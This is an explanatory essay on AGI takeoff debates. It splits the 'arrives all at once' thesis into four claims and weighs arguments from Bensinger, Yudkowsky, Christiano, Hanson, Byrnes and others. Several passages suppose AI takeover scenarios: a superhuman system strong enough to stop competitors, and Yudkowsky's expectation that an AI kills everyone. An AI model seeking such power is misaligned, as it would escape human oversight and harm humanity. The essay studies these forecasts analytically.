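# Does human-level general reasoning about the real world arrive all at once?

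## What the question asks: four separate claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do, across most fields, the intellectual work that people do. No such definition is generally accepted, and researchers have argued for years about how AGI would arrive. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects a single invention. He thinks that human-level reasoning about the physical world is one ability, that it brings competence in all the sciences at once, and that useful narrow technologies may not come before it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler are among those who expect weaker versions or many separate tools to change the world before AGI arrives.

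The dispute involves at least four questions, though the two sides often argue as though there were only one. Evidence that settles one question can leave the others unresolved.

### Narrow systems, general systems and the physical world

A narrow system is one built or trained for one kind of task. The standard example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016. The only possibilities AlphaGo can consider are sequences of positions on a Go board.

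No artificial example of general ability is universally accepted, so the usual example is the human brain. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger points out that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), although evolution never selected them for either. He calls the artificial counterpart "STEM-level AGI", meaning an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. He chose this more precise term because GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, might already count as AGI under some definitions.

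Generality comes in degrees. AlphaZero plays both chess and Go, which makes it somewhat more general than its predecessor, AlphaGo. Generality may also come in kinds. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, though they beat chimpanzees over a wide range of texts or video games. If he is right, a system can gain breadth without gaining much depth, and an observer can't tell which has grown from a long list of tasks the system can do.

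In Go, the whole situation is visible, the rules never change, and a program can play out future positions exactly. Nobody can simulate a hospital or a chemical plant that way, so a reasoner has to model it at several levels of detail and choose, moment by moment, which level matters. An engineer may treat a steel beam as a rigid line when working out loads, as a crystal structure when worrying about cracks, and as an item on an invoice when the supplier is late. MIRI's essay attributes much of the difficulty of real-world reasoning to this choice, because a mind has to devote a large portion of its computing effort to exactly the tiny subset of questions that bear on the problem. Since the problems vary so much, the essay argues, the rules of thumb that direct this effort have to be general too. AlphaGo could rely on rules of thumb about Go. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*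 adds that the real world is larger than the mind of anything acting in it can hold, partly because that mind is part of the world.

Here, "general real-world reasoning" means the ability to model and steer many kinds of physical and social environments, as humans do in science and engineering, without being built specifically for each kind.

### The four claims

The thesis that this ability arrives all at once breaks up as follows.

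- The single-target claim: general real-world reasoning is one thing, which someone invents at a particular time, rather than a collection of separate skills.
- The joint-arrival claim: abilities in different sciences and tasks come together, not one field after another.
- The no-precursor claim: weaker or narrower systems of much practical use may not come before it.
- The sharp-crossing claim: the passage from clearly below human level to at or above it is fast compared with earlier progress.

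During a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Bensinger stated the single-target claim as a supposition that some reachable algorithm, unlike current approaches, can reason about science as well as humans do without an enormous amount of computing power. He said that whether such an algorithm exists is "just a fact about the physical world". The history of other inventions could at most be indirect evidence about it.

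Joint arrival concerns mental machinery more than knowledge. Bensinger allows that a STEM-level AGI might be bad at physics because it never learned any, which is also why many clever people are bad at it. So if a system does chemistry this year and geology next year, the delay counts against joint arrival if researchers had to redesign the system before it could learn geology, but not if it only had to read about geology.

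The no-precursor claim is hard to pin down because "may not" and "much practical use" are vague. Nobody in this dispute denies that narrow AI has uses. MIRI's examples are demanding: performing open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, and matching capable scientists across all the work of one hard science. Bensinger suspects that a narrow system could do these things in principle, but he very strongly expects people to build general reasoners that do them first. A program that drafts letters is therefore very weak evidence against his version of the claim, while a narrow robot surgeon would be strong evidence against it. The broader version, that nothing short of general reasoning will have large economic effects, is a much stronger claim.

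The claims are logically independent, as four imaginary worlds show.

The single-target claim could be true while the other three are false. For example, a laboratory could discover the one algorithm behind all real-world reasoning, but the first version would be weak, and the algorithm would improve over forty years as chips got cheaper. Companies would sell the weak versions from the start. Researchers would also have to adapt the algorithm to each science, so it would reach human level in chemistry ten years before medicine.

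Joint arrival can be true while the other three claims are false. Suppose chemists, surgeons and engineers each develop their own programs, which have no common algorithm and share only the chips they run on. The programs improve at the pace of the chips and earn money throughout. After thirty years of slow progress, they happen to reach human level within the same twelve months.

The no-precursor claim can hold alone only if the skills are again separate, they mature slowly and decades apart, and every valuable job needs nearly all of them. Nobody then makes much money until the last skill is in place. For example, a hospital has no use for a machine that plans an operation perfectly but cannot hold a clamp.

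In a world with only sharp crossings, every field has its own useful, narrow software. Each field's software stays mediocre for years and then passes the whole range of human ability in a few weeks. This happens in chemistry in one decade and in engineering in the next.

These worlds are not equally plausible, and the third is rather contrived. The claims can also be logically independent but strongly connected in practice. If one algorithm underlies reasoning in every field, it would not be surprising for many fields to reach human level at about the same time. In the last world, the crossing is sharp within each field. General reasoning as a whole crosses sharply only if the fields cross at roughly the same time, so a sharp crossing in this stronger sense implies some joint arrival. Evidence for one claim can reasonably raise confidence in another, but someone has to argue for the connection.

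### Jumps in inputs, in ability and in effect

"Sudden" is similarly ambiguous. It can describe a jump in what developers put into a system (computing power, better algorithms), in what the system can do, or in what the system changes in the world. Each of these affects the next, but any of them can jump while the one before it changes smoothly.

Smooth growth in inputs such as spending or chip performance is, by itself, weak evidence that abilities will grow smoothly. According to Yudkowsky in Yudkowsky and Christiano, AlphaGo contained only a small amount of innovation over earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go-playing strength. Conversely, a company can multiply its computing power tenfold and get only a slightly better product.

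A capability jump is a sudden rise in what a system can do, and an impact jump is a sudden rise in its effect on the world. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 is a familiar example of a capability jump without an impact jump. Powered flight went from impossible to possible, but Christiano remarked in a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues that people had to make the machine much better before it was important. Sometimes the obstacle is outside the technology. In Yudkowsky's example, cutting the work of designing a vaccine from a day to an hour would be a large gain in ability but would save almost no time overall, because trials and approvals take up nearly all of the process.

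Light bulbs, by contrast, could improve by small steps and still become useful rather abruptly. Inventors had made bulbs before Edison, but these burned out quickly or used expensive platinum filaments. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, describes how a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind once an invention crosses "a threshold of practicality".

Sharp crossing is a claim about ability, so neither a flat economy nor a booming one can settle it. The no-precursor claim is about use, so the economy is the right place to look for evidence about it.

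### What "takeoff" means

Most of the literature discusses these matters as "takeoff", loosely the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability, or from large economic effect, to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, notes that the specific criteria for a takeoff are generally ambiguous.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

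*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead of elapsed time. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% the world is used to, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. A three-year gap between very powerful and overwhelmingly powerful AI is moderate by Bostrom's definition and could well be slow by Christiano's. Some of Christiano's readers objected that they would call it fast, since few institutions can respond to anything in three years.

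The economic test can also give odd results. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an imagined economy in two parts, one driven by AI and the other by everything else. In an invented example, suppose the ordinary part starts at 100 and grows 3% a year, while the AI part starts at 0.05 and grows tenfold every year. Total output at yearly intervals is then about 100, 104, 111, 159 and 613. Output first doubles within a year in the last step, after rising only about 64% over the four years before that step. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, although the AI part grew at the same rate every year. If the AI part tripled each year instead, output would complete a doubling over four years before it first doubled within one year.

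Yudkowsky made a more basic objection to Christiano's claim that believers in a fast takeoff expect economic growth to jump from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI killed everyone, and no statistician to record the 3,000%. He also thought regulation and slow adoption would keep intermediate systems from showing up in the output figures, however capable they were. Someone who agrees with him will answer "fast" to Christiano's question for reasons that have little to do with whether AI progress is gradual or sudden.

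Bensinger objects to Bostrom's end points because he thinks "human-level intelligence" is a bad concept and "superintelligence" could mean better than any one person or better than all of humanity combined. He would rather ask whether a system can match an average human engineer in at least one rich, messy, real-world scientific area, and later whether it is strong enough to stop anyone from deploying a competitor. The first question is much easier to check than whether a machine is "human-level", because a machine far above people at some tasks and far below at others might not reach that level on any particular day.

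The choice of end points can change a forecast considerably. Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could readily automate 100%. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year and about a 50% chance that it takes less than three, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. When he used the same model of the world but counted only the tasks of AI research and development, the chances were about 10% and 30%.

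Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work, measured in years of progress at the old human pace. Some people expect centuries of progress within months. Even the "slow" view has the world becoming unrecognisable within years, while many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster at most. Cotra also suspects that people who predict AGI within a year or two tend to mean a mild version of it, so they have to predict a longer takeoff.

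The dispute would continue even with better definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it. Forecast dates for such targets can be decades apart. In one survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data under the same definitions, often reach very different conclusions.

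At least one real disagreement concerns a period that Bostrom's definition leaves out. According to Bensinger's essay for MIRI, Christiano does not expect much time to pass between human-level scientific ability and superintelligence either. The two differ over the years before human-level scientific ability, and over what weaker systems will have done by then. All four claims are about this earlier period, before Bostrom's definition starts measuring time.

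### What turns on the answer

The answer affects how much warning and practice people would get. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts that Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If weaker but still powerful systems existed for years beforehand, engineers could observe their failures, test fixes and perhaps use the systems for safety research.

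If useful precursors come first, governments and the public get a warning that is hard to miss. The value of practice with those precursors depends more on the single-target claim, because the lessons may not carry over if general reasoning rests on an algorithm unlike anything before it. With joint arrival, people would lose the chance to learn from AI in one science before it reaches the next, including weapons research. A sharp crossing makes small leads valuable. In Cotra's example, a country's six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons.

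Advance warning helps only if people act on it. Yudkowsky's example in the 2021 debate was Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves that everyone could see, yet rich countries that had secured their own vaccines did not rush to build more factories.

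## The argument for a single threshold

In 2021 Bensinger compared general intelligence to AlphaGo, with the physical world in place of the Go board. A machine with general intelligence could reason through long chains of steps to get a messy environment into a specific, complicated state, as people do when they build a suspension bridge. He called this ability a discrete thing that someone can invent at a particular time. He has since explained his reasons, most fully in his 2023 essay for MIRI.

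1. A program can simulate a Go position exactly, but nobody can simulate the physical world that way.
2. Anything that reasons about the world therefore has to choose which level of detail suits each problem.
3. Problems vary so much that the rules for choosing have to be general.
4. A mind with such rules can do many sciences, because it doesn't need a new set of rules for each.
5. Going from not having an invention to having it is always a jump, and the effect of the jump is as large as the invention is important.

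The first four steps support the single-target and joint-arrival claims. Bensinger needs the fifth step to argue for a sharp crossing. The no-precursor claim depends on the further judgement that engineers will find general reasoners before they find narrow systems for the hardest tasks.

### Boards and molecules

A Go board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, so a program can store a whole position in about 72 bytes. When a player adds a stone, the program can work out the next position exactly. Simulating even a cubic centimetre of water molecule by molecule is impractical, because it contains about 3 × 10²² molecules. A computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about a trillion years to simulate one second of the water, even if it needed only one operation to move one molecule forward by a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds, a normal step in molecular simulation). A real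 simulation would take longer, since it needs many operations to work out how each molecule pulls on its neighbours. Reasoning about the real world therefore requires simplified models, like the engineer's different pictures of a steel beam.

Like a reasoner in the real world, AlphaGo has to choose which possibilities to examine, because the points on a Go board allow about 10¹⁷² arrangements, far too many to search exhaustively. But its designers specified in advance what a position is and what a move does, whereas a plumber has to work out what the situation is before considering what to do about it. Bensinger, in his essay for MIRI, calls some of these problems different in kind from the ones AlphaGo solves. He leaves open whether they would be solved by the programmers, by the training process that finds the system, or by the system itself as it refines its own thinking.

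Step 1 doesn't lead to generality by itself. The designers of a weather model can't simulate molecules either, but they can choose a level of detail once, by dividing the air into a grid of boxes, and use the same grid for every forecast. The rules have to be general only because the problems in step 3 are varied, and how varied they are depends on the job. The argument is therefore much stronger for a machine that must do all of a research chemist's work, from repairing pumps to reviewing grant proposals, than for one that predicts rain.

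### One set of rules or many

Even if the rules have to be general, they need not come from one algorithm. "Try the easiest test first" is good advice in medicine, plumbing and software, and so is "work backwards from the goal". A mind might have hundreds of such rules, each useful in a dozen fields and useless in the rest, with no common algorithm behind them. Step 4 requires only that the rules together cover the sciences, so that mind would be general even though the single-target claim would be false of it.

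It is also unclear why the rules couldn't improve by degrees. A reasoner that picks the right level of detail six times in ten is better than one that picks it five times in ten, and most apprentices go through both stages. Bensinger answers that steady improvement in the machinery need not bring steady improvement in what it can do. He said that even if developers reached AGI by scaling up something like GPT-3, he would expect leaps as the technology first became able to reason about messy physical surroundings. He predicts "click" moments, for both the researchers and the AI, in which many things fall into place at once.

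A geometric series shows how that could happen. Suppose each new insight leads on average to *r* further insights, and each of those leads to *r* more. One initial insight then yields 1/(1 − *r*) insights in total. When *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the total goes from 2 to 2.5. When *r* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the total goes from 5 to 10, and at *r* = 1 it has no limit. This is a plausible mechanism for a sharp crossing, and it requires no new algorithm at the moment of crossing. But observers would see the total double from 5 to 10 before it grew without limit, and a system that turns one insight into ten would already be worth a lot of money. If generality works like this, the crossing is more likely to be sharp but less likely to come without precursors.

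When GPT-3 was still the standard example of a language model, Bensinger wrote that he would be quite surprised if all the core ideas behind the first AGI were more than six years old. Incremental progress could make this prediction come true, so its success wouldn't show that AGI needed a break with earlier methods. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to the transformer design in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and chains of written reasoning in 2024. If a direct descendant of these models became the first AGI in 2028, its newest core idea could be four years old, which is within Bensinger's six-year limit.

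### From zero to one

Bensinger illustrates step 5 with Microsoft Word. When Word first exists, the world changes by about as much as Word can change it, which isn't much. He thinks the same step for AGI would change the world enormously, partly because an insight in one science can lead to dozens in others that depended on it. Being able to do all the sciences at once is therefore worth more than the sum of their separate effects. A general reasoner can also do AI research, so he sees no extra coincidence in the invention speeding up its own improvement.

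In his essay for MIRI, Bensinger expects AGI to pass human scientists almost immediately. People can barely multiply two multi-digit numbers in their heads, while a machine might hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory. Evolution never selected brains for science, but engineers can optimise a machine for it directly. Developers also use far more computing power to find a system than to run it, so whoever trains the first AGI could probably run many copies. Bensinger argues that any one of these advantages might be enough to take AGI past human level, so it would stay near human level long enough for society to adjust only if none of them mattered.

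The Word example exposes a weakness in this argument, though. Word processors already existed when Word came out in 1983, so typists who had WordStar gained only what Word did better. Even a product that improves on the last one by 1% goes from zero to one when it is released. That step is a large jump only if nothing available shortly before could do most of the same work. Christiano denies that this condition will hold, because he expects slightly worse versions to come first.

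Bensinger's definition of the invention of STEM-level AGI has a similar problem. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* dates the invention to the first moment when a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working STEM-level AGI within a year. "Early" STEM-level AGIs are those built within five years of that moment. This makes the claim easier to check, since a historian could in principle date the invention. But a developer might reach that recognition after a sudden breakthrough, or after twenty years of steady progress in which the first system to pass the bar is barely better than the last to fail it. The invention would have a date either way, so the date doesn't show that there was a jump in capability.

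Whether there is a jump depends on how close existing systems already are to human-level reasoning about the real world. In 2021 someone suggested to Bensinger that some systems already reasoned about the messy physical world, at least poorly, and gave three examples: GPT-3 continuing text about physical scenes, MuZero learning models of its environment, and a Tesla driving on Autopilot. Bensinger replied that MuZero and the Tesla didn't count. He could see an argument for GPT-3 but didn't think it was really doing this kind of reasoning. Anyone who gives those systems a small positive score will see gradual progress where Bensinger sees a jump, and neither side had a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

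He allowed that AI's progress in mathematics and language, using far less computing power than a brain, was some evidence against his view. It suggested either that researchers had already found key parts of general reasoning or that machines could do many impressive things without it. The second possibility counts against the no-precursor claim. He thought the record fit joint arrival better. If AI mastered the sciences one at a time, it might by then have been producing most of the progress in biochemistry while years of attempts at aerospace engineering had failed. That hadn't happened, but its absence was weak evidence, since AI wasn't yet producing most of the progress in any science.

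Bensinger concedes that even human brains aren't perfectly general, so his threshold is a point on a scale, and he still has to explain why that point is special. He also thinks a narrow robot surgeon is possible in principle, so his no-precursor claim is only a forecast about what engineers will find first.

### Generality as all or nothing

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that a system is either generally intelligent or not, with no degrees in between.

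The argument is modeled on Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A machine either has this ability or lacks it, and some extremely simple systems have it. Extra features can make those systems faster or more convenient without extending what they can compute in principle. Ruthenis thinks minds face a similar threshold with two parts. A mind must be able to represent any kind of thing, however unlike the things it already knows, and to plan using whatever it has represented. People seem to have both abilities. Someone who hears the rules of a new board game can work out a few sensible tactics before playing it, whereas an animal, on Ruthenis's account, learns what a new fruit is good for by eating it.

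If this is right, it explains why generality couldn't be a collection of separate rules, which Bensinger's steps don't. But Turing-completeness is a poor guide to ability. Ordinary computers have had it for decades, and researchers have combined it with planning in many ways. The theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable model of its surroundings when it chooses an action, so it is about as general as anything could be. Nobody can run it, and critics of Ruthenis point out that the approximations people can run haven't brought a matching gain in results. Programmers have also designed Turing-complete languages in which it is almost impossible to write anything useful. A mind could likewise be fully general in principle and still need decades of improvement before it was useful enough to employ.

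Ruthenis accepts part of this. The general component might first appear with very little computing power, inside a system that mostly relies on older habits, and the system would then have to grow into its abilities. Performance could therefore rise slowly even if the mechanism is either present or absent. Ruthenis argues that the crossing would still be sharp because language models already have so much skill and computing power that the first one to gain real generality would have far more than it needs. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about the state of AI at a particular time, and someone could reject it and still think generality is binary.

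The binary view is also hard to test. Ruthenis pictures a language model as a tree of problem-solving templates with blanks in them. A user can give the model an equation with an invented variable name, such as "vulpnftj", and the model puts the name in the right blank. Templates higher up the tree do the same for whole kinds of mathematics or philosophy. A model with enough templates could answer nearly any question without being able to make a new one. Ruthenis admits that a weak general intelligence would therefore look much like a very good system of templates from outside. This means most evidence about what models can do can't refute the binary claim, but it also makes the claim less useful for predicting what they will do next.

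One defender of the same distinction compares language models to a polynomial that approximates a function well over part of its range and badly elsewhere. In this view, the approximation might automate AI research and transform the world without ever becoming real general reasoning. The defender thus keeps the single-target claim but gives up the no-precursor claim completely.

### Compact or ensemble

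*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* sets out two competing hypotheses that make the single-target claim easier to examine. Under the compact hypothesis, some method that isn't a bundle of narrower methods can solve most real-world problems efficiently. Under the ensemble hypothesis, an efficient general mind has to be a collection of narrow methods, together with something that selects, combines or creates them. "Compact" here means undivided, not short, so AIXI isn't compact even though its definition is short.

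If the compact hypothesis is true, a system that gets better at predicting the weather should also get somewhat better at predicting illness, because it uses the same method for both. If the ensemble hypothesis is true, the system has to learn each field more or less separately, so each improvement helps in fewer fields and takeoff is slower. Strongly superhuman intelligence might then never be worth paying for. Part of the economic case for this is a calculation in which better predictions bring exponentially shrinking gains. That calculation only covers activities that work like placing bets, such as selling insurance, and it may fail badly in markets where a small lead wins everything.

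Evidence from the brain is mixed. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Babies of six months are about as good with monkey faces as with human ones, but by nine months they are better with human ones. If the brain used one universal method of recognition, it probably wouldn't need a special part for faces or lose some of its range with practice. But in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading Braille, which suggests that specialised regions develop through a flexible method of learning. All of this concerns perception, which evolution has had much longer to refine than abstract reasoning, so it may be weak evidence about how people do chemistry.

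The Braille readers also make the choice less clear-cut, because the ensemble hypothesis allows for a mind that creates new specialists as it needs them. If one method creates them all, someone might invent that method, and the single-target claim could be true of an ensemble. The claim would be harder to defend if each specialist needed a different method.

### A brain in a box

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) says he thinks that a single method of this kind exists and that the human cortex runs on it. He describes the cortex as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, which start out more or less random and learn vision, language, movement and reasoning. The instructions for the brain, including this algorithm, have to fit in the genome, which is rather small. He calls the undiscovered algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and believes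 that large language models lack it.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to work out for itself how to do robotics or industrial design, without a research project to adapt it, much as a person can learn to operate a new remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice. This is about the strongest form of the joint-arrival claim, but the AI would still have to learn individual subjects. Byrnes imagines it spending a day reading about cryptocurrency before it becomes an expert.

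Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, compared with the millions of person-years in the forecast *AI 2027*. He expects this to happen within zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would begin with a system that nobody would take seriously and end with one that surpasses people at nearly everything. Superintelligence could therefore appear before anyone had sold a weaker version. He guesses that the training might need only about one consumer graphics card, and he doesn't think the AI would have to improve itself for this to happen.

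Byrnes's support for the no-precursor claim is strange because he expects the new kind of AI, which would have no useful precursors of its own, to arrive in a world already full of useful language models. He expects them to be cheaper and far more widespread by then, and people to take them for granted as they do mobile phones. His argument also depends on language models not reaching superintelligence first. He firmly believes they won't, but he admits that he could be wrong and doesn't argue for this belief in the essay.

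Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need so little work to go from "impressive" to "superhuman" because it would learn differently from a language model. Language models mostly imitate human text, which brings them quickly to what people already know but, he thinks, gives them no obvious way to go much further. A brain-like system would be more like AlphaZero, which started from random play and learned by playing against itself. Most of the effort goes into reaching the level of a skilled human, and a bit more training takes the program well beyond it. Children who grew up without a grammatical language, such as those who created Nicaraguan Sign Language, invented one. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on text without grammar would do the same.

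A reply posted under *Foom & Doom 1* disputes the inference that a simple core algorithm would take little time to develop. The commenter points out that thirty pages could explain much of how a modern language model works, yet researchers needed many years to get there. Developers could also mix imitation with almost any other kind of training, and might be able to combine the new algorithm with existing language models. In that case, there would be useful intermediate systems, and the transition to human-level reasoning would be slower.

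Bensinger's first premise creates another problem for the comparison with AlphaZero. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a program can simulate Go exactly. Nobody can simulate chemistry that way, so a machine that is learning chemistry eventually has to wait for reactions to finish. When a reader raised a version of this objection, Byrnes replied that a superintelligent AI could run hundreds of thousands of experiments at once. A machine with enough laboratories could do that, but this doesn't help a machine in a basement reach human level.

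Christiano would say that speed, copying and size are advantages that are easy to obtain, so developers will use them early to make up for other weaknesses, and progress will be smoother. Byrnes answers that there must then be a bottleneck that permits impressive results but still prevents superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who expects smooth progress. Slow feedback from the physical world seems like a decent candidate, at least for the experimental sciences, but it is a much weaker one for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check its own work.

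It is also odd that nobody has found the algorithm if it is so simple and valuable. Byrnes concedes that technologies with this much profit at stake rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but he relies more on the example of the cortex, which already works even though nobody can yet explain how.

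Others agree that the core is simple but think researchers have known the basic architecture for decades, and that general intelligence comes from making it bigger, much as mammals of very different abilities share one brain design. If so, the core's simplicity is no reason to expect a surprise. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* treats Bensinger's expectation that AGI will vastly outperform people almost immediately as a recent variant of the "foom" idea. It assigns a small probability to the extreme case, in which an AGI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

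### Whether people are general

All these arguments take the human brain as proof that general intelligence exists. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reject this example in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he loses to programs that aren't particularly hard to write, so they consider him good at chess only relative to other humans, who are bad at it.

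They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, suppose an unknown rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of eight objects, which makes 256 possible rules. After a learner has seen the answers for seven objects, two rules still fit, one assigning "yes" to the eighth object and the other "no". If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, every learner would get the last answer right half the time. A learner can do better only by assuming in advance that some rules are more likely than others, and it will do worse wherever those assumptions are false.

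Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people with finite memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it is equally damaging to Ruthenis's argument, which also relies on what a mind could do in principle.

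Bensinger can give a better reply, because his argument doesn't require a mind that can solve every possible problem. The theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely, and nearly all of them are patternless tables that no scientist will ever meet. The physical world has regularities. The same laws of motion apply to pumps and planets, and looking for simple causes helps in geology as well as in medicine. A mind that specialised in worlds like this one would be narrow by the theorem's standards, but it could still do every science that people do, which is all that STEM-level AGI requires.

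The chess example also leaves out that people wrote the programs. People can't calculate like a chess engine, but they understood chess and computers well enough to build one. A general reasoner can be valuable for the specialized programs it builds, even if it is mediocre at each of their tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal close to what Bensinger expects: an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, as well as at useful tasks they can't. Such an AI would easily qualify as STEM-level AGI. The remaining disagreement is about how people will build it and what they will build first. Goldfeder and colleagues don't expect one architecture to be enough, and they argue that with limited resources, a system specialized in folding proteins will do so better than one that also has to fold laundry. If so, companies have good reason to build specialists early, which weakens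 the no-precursor claim. But they also grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. How much structure chemistry shares with surgery is an empirical question that can't be resolved from the theorem alone.

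## The argument that weaker versions come first

Christiano expects companies to sell something slightly worse than AGI before anyone builds AGI, and his 2018 essay gives two main premises for this. The first is that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will probably make the worse version first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would bring almost as much economic growth and military power as the full version. If both hold, AI will transform the world before the full system exists, and the no-precursor claim is false.

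Christiano's argument also requires that people want the weaker version enough to build it. Otherwise, it could be possible for years without anyone building it. In the passages that Yudkowsky answered in 2021, Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily. He argues that if a laboratory can raise a billion dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half a billion on an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of absurd profits.

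Ruthenis would object that generality has no weaker version, because a mind either has it or lacks it. Christiano answers that designers can choose when to cross such a threshold. They can usually get more of one quality by giving up some of another, so if generality is very valuable, they will accept a slow and expensive system to get it early. The first general system would then be rather poor. Early digital cameras took worse pictures than film cameras, but newspapers bought them because they needed the pictures immediately.

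Yudkowsky found it very plausible that generality would first appear in a system simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. He doubted that such a system would be weak overall, because it might write code, do exact arithmetic and think far faster than any early human. Its developers could also soon give it a hundred times more computing power.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to other possible causes of a jump. He expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He also expects that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will be adding only modestly to its output, so their leaving won't remove a sharp bottleneck. This gives the order of events but not the time between them. Yudkowsky complained that the argument assumed "before" meant five years before, when it could just as well mean five days. For Christiano to be right, people must have enough time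 to build, sell and use the worse version, which depends on how fast AI is improving by then.

### The four-year test

Christiano quantifies that time with a test for a slow takeoff, in which world output must complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. The four-year doubling has to finish first because, in a growing economy, any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which output at least doubled. Without that requirement, the test would be trivial. AI Impacts also quotes a companion prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling.

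World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If the next doubling took 16 years and the ones after it took 8, 4, 2 and 1, the sequence would easily pass the test for a slow takeoff, even though output would grow eightfold in the last seven years. Christiano guessed that the gap between AI that brings growth of about 50% a year and AI that brings 100% would be years, not months or decades.

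Christiano isn't certain that takeoff will be slow. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He counts as the leading gradualist only in comparison with people like Yudkowsky, and some of their dispute is about how confident anyone should be.

The test can also fail when the argument behind it is sound. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a two-part economy in which tenfold yearly growth in AI output counts as a fast takeoff, even though each system could be only slightly better than the one before. Someone who expects superintelligence two years after the first very powerful systems should also expect a "fast" result, because two years is too short for those systems to produce a four-year doubling.

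### Hanson's many inventions and Drexler's services

Hanson's gradualism differs from Christiano's. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson compared the AI revolution to the agricultural and industrial ones. Many people invented many things over decades, and each invention helped with the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. By the end the world had changed completely, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that, in this account, industrialization didn't happen at any single moment. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading.

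Hanson doubts that AGI is a discrete product that someone could invent at a particular time and place. Christiano tends to agree, but with much less confidence, and he doesn't think the argument for slow takeoff depends on this or on Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that intelligence is messy and has many parts. That seems right, because even if one algorithm underlies all real-world reasoning, companies could sell weak versions of it for years before any version became dangerous.

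Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a third possibility, in which general ability comes from a growing set of services. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and one of the jobs is developing new services. Together the services could eventually do everything people would want from an AGI, though no single service would be one. Progress could still be very fast, because AI services would do more and more of the research that produces new ones.

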